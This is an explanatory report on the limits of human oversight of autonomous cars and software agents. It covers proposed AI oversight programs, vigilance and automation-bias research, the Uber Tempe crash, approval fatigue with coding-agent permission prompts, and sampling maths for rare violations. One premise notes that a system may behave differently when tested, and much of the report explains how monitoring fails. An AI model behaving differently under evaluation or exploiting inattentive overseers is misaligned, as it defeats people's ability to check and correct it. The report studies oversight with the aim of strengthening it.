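# The limits of human oversight of autonomous devices, and auditing them with AI

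## What oversight means and the argument that people need AI to do it

Human oversight of autonomous devices means checking whether machines that choose their own actions follow the law and ethical standards, and stopping or correcting them when they don't. These machines include robotaxis, drones, robots and a growing number of software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Inspectors, auditors and police have long overseen people and simpler machines. Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) argued in *Keeping AI Legal* that human overseers need the help of other AI programs to oversee machines guided by AI. Amitai Etzioni was a sociologist at George Washington University, and his son, Oren Etzioni, is a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence at the time.

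The Etzionis' first example is a traffic stop. In November 2015, a police officer in Mountain View, California, pulled over a Google self-driving car that was holding up traffic. They consider whether he could have cited the passenger, the owner, the programmer or the car's computer, and none of them looks like an obvious candidate.

Press reports from that week help clarify the case. The car was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A first for Google's self-driving car* (2015), and Google said it had capped the prototype at 25 mph for safety. A person on board took the controls and pulled over. The police department said any ticket would go to the person in the car, but the officer wrote none and instead talked to the operators about impeding traffic. Someone was always behind the wheel because the rules required it, as the Associated Press noted in *No Ticket,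 No Driver*.

The puzzle became a practical problem ten years later, in 2025, when police in San Bruno, also in California, saw a robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. The car was run by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. Police could not issue a ticket because there was no human driver, the department said in a statement that appears in Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. State law tied a citation to a licensed person, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). California passed a law to tighten oversight of driverless cars in 2024, Jacobs notes, but the rules that let police cite the companies did not take effect until 1 July 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets out the new procedure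 in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). An officer who observes an alleged traffic violation may now issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the incident as dangerous. Many other places that allow driverless cars still have no clear way to issue a moving violation, according to Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, although parking tickets go to the registered owner.

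So a legislature settled the question of whom to cite without any AI, and in both traffic stops the officers easily saw what the car had done. If people need AI to oversee these machines, it must be because some violations happen when nobody is there to see them, or because a person could see them and not recognise them as violations.

### Watching, auditing and the power to stop

In this report, an autonomous device is a machine guided by AI that chooses its own actions without asking a person each time (the Etzionis say "smart instrument"). The AI that guides it is the operational program. An oversight program is a separate program that checks the operational program (the Etzionis call it an "AI Guardian"). A violation is an act that breaks a stated legal rule or ethical standard, even if it causes no harm, as with an illegal U-turn on a deserted road.

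Monitoring means watching a device while it acts, in time to intervene. Auditing means examining records, tests or the system itself to judge whether it complied with a standard, and it may happen months after the event. Control is the power to stop or correct the device. Laws and standards often use "human oversight" for all three without distinguishing them. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize the EU's AI Act, among other texts, for this. They reserve "control" for measures that people take before or during operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" mostly for work done afterwards or at the level of policy: detecting failures, repairing the damage, and giving people a reason to do better. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use "oversight" more broadly, for deliberate activity in which people both monitor a system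 and intervene when necessary. The broader sense suits the Etzionis' proposal better, since some of the programs they imagine would act as well as monitor.

A person or an agency can watch a device without being able to control it, and the reverse is also possible. California's regulators can limit the size of a robotaxi fleet, its speed, and the places and weather in which it drives, under rules that the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In November 2026 the department barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Such an order is a very strong form of control, and it does not require anyone to watch a particular car. A pedestrian who films a robotaxi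 running a red light, by contrast, is watching the car but cannot control it. Gaube and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs both enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough causal influence to carry the action out. They warn about arrangements that make a person responsible for preventing harm but give them no real means of preventing it.

It helps to break oversight into four steps:

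1. Observing the act: someone or something has to register what the device did.
2. Recognising a violation: the act has to be compared with a rule.
3. Judging responsibility: was the cause a deliberate choice by a person, a mistake, or something that the program learned by itself?
4. Intervening: stopping the device, correcting it, or penalising whoever answers for it.

In San Bruno the first two steps took seconds and the third had no legal answer. In a thought experiment in Etzioni and Etzioni, even the first step takes work. A bank uses an AI program to grant or refuse loans, having stipulated that the software must not use race or any stand-in for it, such as zip code. Black applicants sue, and they give the court examples of the program refusing them while approving white applicants with equal or worse credit scores. A single applicant, who sees only his or her own refusal, could hardly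 have noticed this pattern. Comparing the records completes the second step. But the court still doesn't know whether the bank secretly told its programmers to use race or the program arrived at a proxy on its own, and the law generally punishes deliberate offences more harshly than unintended ones.

People can have different roles in these steps. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, a later article by the Etzionis in Issues in Science and Technology, explains the usual terms using weapons as examples. With a human "in the loop", the machine needs a person's command before it acts; their example is Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. With a human "on the loop", the machine may select targets and fire on its own, but a person supervises and can override it; their example is a sentry robot that South Korea placed on its border with the North. A fully autonomous weapon operates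 without any human input.

The same terms roughly fit cars. The person behind the wheel of the 2015 Google car was on the loop. A remote assistant, who responds to a robotaxi's queries without driving it, is in the loop while handling a query and at best on the loop the rest of the time. A bill in the California senate would limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor at once, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. The worry behind such a limit is that someone supervising many vehicles can interrupt only the one they are looking at.

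Putting a person in the loop is sometimes the safer arrangement, but if the person only approves decisions that a computer has already made, they may add little more than a "veneer of human oversight", as Manheim and Homewood put it. They allow that an in-the-loop design can work if somebody designs it for oversight and can give a substantive argument that it works.

### How good is a checker?

Any checker, human or program, misses some violations and wrongly flags some lawful decisions. Suppose a device makes 1,000 decisions and a checker looks at all of them. The numbers below are invented.

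| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Lawful decisions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All decisions | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all decisions that are violations, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the checker flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of lawful decisions that the checker flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged decisions that are violations, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

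Most of this checker's flags are wrong, even though it catches nine violations in ten and rarely flags a lawful decision, because lawful decisions far outnumber violations. Anyone who claims that a person or a program can oversee a device should report at least the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, plus a rough estimate of the base rate of violations.

### The argument in steps

In their papers, the Etzionis base the case for oversight programs on three premises. Research on human attention and on the testing of AI systems adds two more that strengthen the case.

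1. Autonomous devices make numerous decisions on their own, beyond the guidelines that their programmers gave them.
2. Their operational programs are opaque: people cannot follow the steps that lead from the input to the decision.
3. The programs learn, so they change after release.
4. Human attention fails on rare events.
5. A system may behave differently when somebody is testing it.

Conclusion: unaided people cannot ensure that autonomous devices comply with the law and with ethical standards.

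Further conclusion: people need oversight programs.

The first premise is the least controversial. A self-driving car constantly chooses its speed and its distance from the car ahead, and no inspector could review each choice. But inspectors could check a sample, as auditors have always done with things too numerous to check one by one. Much depends on what "ensure" means. Etzioni and Etzioni themselves remark that civil societies do not seek full enforcement of the law and get by with sporadic enforcement. If that standard is good enough for human drivers, unaided people have to catch only some of a fleet's violations, and the question is how many.

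The Etzionis base their argument mainly on opacity. They write that an expert witness in the bank case would have to tell the court that no human being can "read" the program to find out where its bias came from, and that the program keeps no record of its steps. In their companion article for computer scientists, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), they borrow a distinction between three kinds of opacity from Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley. A program may be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because the public lacks the training to understand it, or because machine learning and the number of programmers involved leave even the people who built it unable to understand it. A court order can deal with secrecy, and an expert can make up for a lack of training, so only the third kind gives any reason to bring in another program.

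Even then, the plaintiffs in the bank example prove discrimination without understanding the program, by comparing its decisions in similar cases. The Etzionis don't dwell on this, but it shows that an opaque program can still leave a readable record of its decisions. Opacity therefore mainly hinders the third step, responsibility, and affects the second much less.

The third premise is that certification becomes outdated. On this view, cars that learn as they drive cannot be "tested and certified before hitting the road" on the assumption that their guidance will stay the same. The Etzionis' favourite example is a self-driving car that notices other cars speeding and starts to speed too, but their evidence for it is weak. The news story they cite in the law article is headlined "Google's Driverless Cars Designed to Exceed Speed Limit", which suggests that an engineer chose the speeding and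 the car did not learn it. Their Issues in Science and Technology article adds the Tesla that killed its occupant in Florida in 2016 while travelling nine miles per hour over the limit, but a speed reading can't show whether a car learned to speed or a person set it to. The premise still holds in a simpler form. Jacobs reports that Waymo says it uses real-world data to improve its system over time, so next year's software will differ from the software that regulators examined this year. A maker that sends out updates can at least record what it changed and when, which makes this sort of change easier to oversee than a car that changes its own behaviour as it drives.

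The Etzionis touch on the fourth premise when they point out that a program, unlike a passenger, would not tire of checking the speed limit. Gaube and colleagues state the premise more directly, writing that human overseers can fail to detect a system's errors or fail to intervene effectively. Putting a person in every vehicle and telling them to pay attention is therefore not an adequate answer to the first three premises. The fifth premise means that testing the device thoroughly before release is not an adequate answer either. If an operational program can tell a test from ordinary work, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it appears of how the device will behave on the street.

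Together, the five premises make the first conclusion plausible, at least for devices that act often and rarely break rules. The further conclusion also requires an oversight program to be better than a person on these points. But an oversight program is a program too, so it may be just as opaque, it may also change, and it will have its own false-alarm rate. The Etzionis reply that designers build such programs specifically to oversee, and that unreliable ones would lose users as unreliable auditors lose clients. They concede that they know of no way to construct a perfect system.

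Some rules can be enforced more simply, by building in a fixed limit. Google capped its slow car of 2015 at 25 mph, so the car could not have learned to speed. Manheim and Homewood note that in narrow applications people can often define strict limits and have software enforce them, as engineers routinely do for devices such as fuel-injector pumps that work too fast for anyone to supervise. But nobody knows how to write a fixed limit against discriminating by proxy. Rules of that kind most need an oversight program, and it is probably also hardest to build one that works for them.

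### The programs that the Etzionis proposed

Across the two articles of 2016 the Etzionis sketch six types of oversight program.

- An interrogator would find out why something happened. A company has bought several hundred drones, and drones from the same manufacturer keep crashing. Did workers who oppose drones sabotage them, is the design at fault, or is it the operational program? In the law article the case is a bank's program that calls in a cancer patient's loan. The interrogator would establish whether the program used illegally obtained medical records or inferred the illness from purchases such as a wig and vitamin supplements, which was legal.
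- An auditor would review decisions for errors and conflicts of interest. One example is a hospital system called APACHE that helps to determine treatment for patients in intensive care, and that doctors may find hard to contradict for fear of a lawsuit. Another is financial-planning software that might steer its users towards investments in which its developers have a stake.
- A monitor would ride along in a self-driving car and make sure that what the car learns does not lead it to break the law, for example by copying drivers who speed.
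- An inspector would review cyber-security programs, such as those that restrict access to information, and would report unauthorised access and follow up the response.
- An enforcer would act on a breach. If hackers repeatedly got into a military contractor's computers, it would warn the contractor, and if the contractor ignored the warnings it would alert the contractor's clients or suspend its clearance.
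- An ethics bot would infer a person's moral preferences from their past behaviour and pass them on to the devices they own. It might tell someone's financial program to invest only in socially responsible companies, green ones in particular, and to make a yearly donation to the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

These are different jobs. The monitor would mostly observe and recognise during the act, the auditor would do so afterwards, and the enforcer would intervene. The interrogator would have the most ambitious job, judging responsibility, and it isn't clear that a program could do that by looking inside another program. If a bank's managers told their programmers to use race, for example, the evidence may be in an email rather than in the program. The ethics bot hardly belongs on the list, because it would supply a device with standards, and some other program would still have to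 check whether the device kept to them.

The Etzionis also give two answers to how clever an oversight program must be. In the article for computer scientists, they compare it to a circuit breaker, which is reliable despite being far simpler than the electrical system it protects. In the law article, they say that AI Guardians "will need to become smarter" as operational programs improve. Both answers could be right for different rules. Like a circuit breaker, a monitor that compares a car's speed with the posted limit responds to one measurable quantity crossing a threshold. An interrogator that has to tell a stolen medical record from a lucky inference must do more than check one quantity against a threshold.

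In 2016 all of this was a proposal without experimental support. Neither article describes a working oversight program or reports how many violations one caught or how often it raised a false alarm. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* is a call for research. It suggests that researchers start by trying to formalise laws and values, collecting examples of legal and ethical dilemmas labelled with the desired outcome so that programs can learn from them, and building systems that a person can safely switch off. The law article's claim that such programs would need "only a tiny fraction" of the time and resources of human reviewers was also a prediction, and the article gives no figure for it.

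## What people miss when they watch a reliable machine

If human attention fails on rare events, making a machine safer makes its human monitor worse, because a safer machine has fewer failures to catch. Psychologists have studied this problem for about eighty years, mostly without AI in mind. They have found three fairly separate ways a willing person can miss something in plain view. Attention declines during a long watch, people overlook things they seldom find, and they stop checking a machine that is usually right. A remedy for one may not help with another.

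### Long watches

During the Second World War, observers in British aircraft watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and in 1948 he published an experiment that became the model for the field. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in equal steps and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about tank crews.

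Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In most tasks it is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although nobody has settled what causes it.

One long dispute is over whether people on watch stop noticing the signals or become less willing to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures how well someone tells signals from everything else by a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

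d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the same as sensitivity, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a watcher at first reports 84% of signals and wrongly reports 16% of non-signals. The z-values are about 1 and −1, so d′, the difference between them, is 2. An hour later the same watcher reports 69% of signals and 7% of non-signals. The z-values are now about 0.5 and −1.5, so d′ is still 2. The watcher can tell signals from non-signals as well as before, but wants more evidence before reporting one, and so misses 31% of signals, up from 16%.

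Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute over why watchers miss signals back to 1963, when one pair of researchers found that watchers had become more cautious and another pair found that their sensitivity (d′) had dropped. Some early investigators thought that caution explains the misses when events come slowly, and that sensitivity suffers more when they come fast. Klein and Feltmate point to a third possibility, that people stop paying attention for a while, which lowers hits and false alarms together. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that the detection rate alone can't settle which explanation is right. A supervisor can ask an over-cautious watcher to report more doubtful cases and accept some extra false alarms, but that won't help with a watcher who has stopped paying attention.

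Watchers detect signals more slowly and less accurately when the uneventful background events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. This is a problem for anyone watching a device that makes many decisions a minute. However, *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance. They still missed signals throughout, so the lack of a decline doesn't necessarily mean they performed well.

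### Rare targets

People can also miss things because they are rare, even without watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

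Because of this low-prevalence effect, an inspector who catches nearly everything when tested in a training exercise full of violations may do much worse on the street, where violations are rare. Expertise doesn't obviously help. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which radiologists and airport security officers showed patterns similar to those of novices. According to the paper, well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target.

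The usual explanation is that people who expect to find nothing demand more evidence before they call something a target, and also give up the search sooner. But giving up sooner can't explain all the misses. In *No stone unturned*, people turned virtual cubes around to look for a letter T on one of the sides. They missed more targets when 10% of trials had one than when 50% did, even though they spent just as long on the trials without a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at the same two rates in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

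Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard experiment in which the effect appeared only when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. Without that feedback, people didn't find out how rare the hazards were and didn't become so cautious. It is hard to say which condition is closer to real oversight. Someone who audits loan decisions may never learn what they missed, while a person behind the wheel of a test car gets a kind of feedback all day, since nearly every moment of inattention ends without a crash.

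### Machines that are usually right

Mackworth's pointer gave no advice, whereas an autonomous device mostly gets things right on its own, and the person watching it knows that. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on this in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its failures warrant, typically because other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

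In the classic 1993 experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People caught far fewer of the faults it missed when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The difference disappeared when monitoring the automation was their only task.

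Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in 1999, also with a simulated flight. Participants without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered. Those with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to point out, even though the gauges showed everything they needed. When the aid recommended something wrong, many followed it even though it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate. An aid can still be worth having if it catches enough that people would miss by themselves, but a person and a machine are not two independent checkers, because the person relies on the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

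### The person left at the controls

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make the human job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary mix of the rest, including the hardest. The operator's remaining jobs are to watch the automatic system and to take over when it goes wrong. Mackworth had already shown that people are bad at watching. Taking over requires skill and a sense of what the system has been doing, and both fade in someone who no longer runs it by hand. Bainbridge called it impossible for a person to check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer decides faster or weighs more information than a person can. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Her paper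 was an argument about industrial plants and cockpits, not an experiment, but it describes a crash 35 years later fairly well.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report.

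| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The classification changes again, and the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an imminent collision but holds back from braking for one second |
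| 0.2 | The car begins to slow and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg in good time. But whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms, and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. It had also disabled Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking while the automated system was driving, which left the operator as the only backup.

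Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing its operators ineffectively and not taking adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. The board also faulted Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, had crossed outside a crosswalk.

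In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this sort of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and whoever built it. Elish developed the idea from older cases, including the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of these cases focused far more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had made those mistakes likely.

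Tempe fits the idea only in part. Vasquez could have braked at any moment, and nobody made her watch a show, so she had some control. But Uber had given one person a job that, according to decades of research, people do badly, and had hardly checked whether she was doing it. Only she answered for the result in court. Gaube and colleagues' warning about responsibility without the means to prevent harm applies more directly to people further from the controls, such as a remote assistant who gives a robotaxi a wrong answer about a stopped school bus.

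### Approving what a software agent does

Software agents have brought the same arrangement into office work. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed a loss of attention to "approval fatigue", in which users who have seen many similar requests start approving them without examining them.

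A 97% approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A careful user might refuse 9 of the dangerous requests and 21 harmless ones, while a careless user refuses 1 dangerous request and 29 harmless ones. Both have approved 97%. If the agent never asked for anything dangerous, a perfect reviewer might approve every request. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they do object to some things. This comparison is ambiguous, though, since users may reject a plan because they want something different, and a plan may deserve rejection far more often than a routine command does.

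Distinguishing careful users from careless ones requires planting a request that is known to be dangerous (a seeded violation). Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in the session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

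These numbers are much better evidence of careless approval than the 97%, but they have weaknesses. The testers worked in a test environment and might have checked more carefully if their own code had been at risk. Each saw a single dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking one person getting tired. Anthropic also ran the study itself, while making the case for a product that replaces most of the prompts with an automated check. Still, only a very large correction would turn 13.6% into adequate oversight. Outside the experiment, many users have stopped reviewing altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

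Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched the agent work. They did most of their oversight before it started, by setting limits and agreeing on a plan, or after it had finished, by reviewing the code. In review they relied on shortcuts, such as skimming, assuming that the agent had followed its plan, and treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. They also tended to trust the agent most where they knew least. One developer said of the code for a feature shipped in Go, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but had not known the programming language a month before and was in no position to recognise a mistake.

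Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could review in full, not as laziness. Interviews can't show how many errors got through. The developers also mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to check the result instead of watching. An agent that runs for hours produces much more to check.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, build on findings like these to argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than its user can read them, so the user starts to approve by habit. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice at the task and becomes worse at judging it. Mitchell and colleagues add a problem that Bainbridge could not have foreseen, which is that developers of AI systems often use human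 approval as a training signal. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward the system for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken the next round of oversight further.

Some parts of this argument have better support than others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people approve actions out of habit. For the claim that they lose skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into people who use AI to do their work, including a study of brain activity during essay writing, and on developers' accounts of their own experience. Using an AI to write an essay isn't the same as overseeing an AI, although with agents the same person often does both. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, not as something they observed.

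They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan already under way. That is a real difference, but it shows only that adapting will be harder.

### How much better people can do

The best objection to these studies is that they test people in badly designed jobs. Nobody has to make one person stare at a dial for two hours or answer a hundred near-identical prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of an agent, and recommends that they make decisions at defined points instead, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI,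 and planted errors to reveal when a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Policies that only require a human overseer, which the scholar Ben Green has criticised, do not guarantee any of these measures.

In experiments, Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later study that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. These results support rotation and short shifts, and are strong evidence against relying on warnings and reminders of duty for safety.

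Planted targets can also help people notice rare events. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed known targets into a search and told people afterwards whether they had found them. People then missed fewer of the real rare targets. But the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, and little of it carried over to other kinds of target. A company could use this method to keep its reviewers alert to illegal U-turns, but it would help less with violations that nobody had thought to plant.

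Some evidence also supports giving people something active to do. In the 1993 study, automation with constant reliability caused trouble only when people had competing tasks, so the activity has to be part of the monitoring, not a distraction from it. Experiments with many sources of signals suggest that a moderately demanding task can prevent the decline over time, even if people still miss some signals.

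Driver monitoring addresses the most obvious failure in Tempe. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and added a system that detects when the operator looks away. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues tested whether reminding drivers to pay attention is enough to prevent crashes. On a test track, 76 drivers supervised cars with highly reliable assistance, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end of the drive, the car headed for a stationary vehicle or a large garbage bag and did not avoid it. Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, so an eye-tracking camera would have rated them as attentive. Many of them crashed because they expected the car to act.

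Cutting the number of approval requests would probably help too. But in Anthropic's experiment, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when they met it early, before the prompts had piled up. Fatigue can explain why the share who didn't approve it fell from 17% to 5% later on, but not why most testers approved it almost from the start. So asking less often won't be enough unless each request also gives the user a reason to stop and the information to judge it.

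## How many decisions must be checked to find a rare violation

An inspector can examine a random sample of a device's recorded decisions in short sessions, while well rested, instead of watching the device all day. This avoids most of the problems with long watches, but violations are as rare in a random sample as they are in the device's normal operation, so the inspector may have to examine a great many decisions to find one.

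### The chance of finding one

Let p be the base rate and s the reviewer's sensitivity. A decision drawn at random is a violation with probability p, and the reviewer recognises a violation with probability s, so a single check finds one with probability ps. It finds nothing with probability 1 − ps. If the checks are independent, n checks in a row find nothing with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ. Therefore:

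chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, a reviewer must check roughly 3/(ps) decisions, where p is the share of decisions that are violations and s is the chance that the reviewer recognizes a violation when checking it. If 1 decision in 10,000 is a violation and the reviewer never misses one, that is about 30,000 checks. At two minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. A reviewer who misses violations as often as Jeremy Wolfe's volunteers missed rare targets (s = 0.7) would need about 42,800 checks, and one as inattentive as Anthropic's testers (s = 0.136) would need about 220,000.

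The table gives the work needed for a 95% chance of finding one violation, at two minutes a check.

| Base rate | Checks if s = 1 | Hours | Checks if s = 0.7 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 | 430 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 4,280 | 143 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 42,800 | 1,430 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 100,000 | 4.28 million | 143,000 |

When failures are common, a small number of random checks is likely to find one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question researchers at AI companies to find out whether the researchers understand the work that AI has done for them. If a quarter of projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.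 Bodkin et al. write that at lower rates, auditors need clues about where the failures are.

As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 30,000 checks give the same 95% chance of finding at least one violation whether a fleet makes ten million decisions a month or ten billion, because the total doesn't appear in the formula. So the Etzionis' first premise, that autonomous devices make too many decisions for people to review, matters much less if the aim is only to learn whether violations happen than if the aim is to catch them. Ten billion decisions at this base rate include a million violations, and 30,000 checks would find about three.

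Reviewers may also pay less attention to each piece of output when there is more of it. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects grew while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

### What a clean sample proves

If an inspector checks n decisions and finds no violations, the true violation rate may still be above zero. If the rate were p, an inspector who catches every violation would find none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

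If a reviewer finds no violations in a sample of 30,000 decisions, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 in 10,000. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of violations, it could be as high as about 1 in 7,000. A reviewer who recognises almost no violations will also report a clean sample, so these limits mean little unless someone has measured what share of violations the reviewer catches.

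In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the end of 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

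The figure of 275 million miles is a lower bound, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles. The same arithmetic applies to violations. An inspector who wants to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20% must find about 96 violations, which takes about 960,000 checks even if the inspector never misses one.

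Ten years later, robotaxis have driven the smallest of these distances. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports growth of about 50 million miles a quarter, so the total probably passed 275 million in July and reached roughly 320 million by the end of September.

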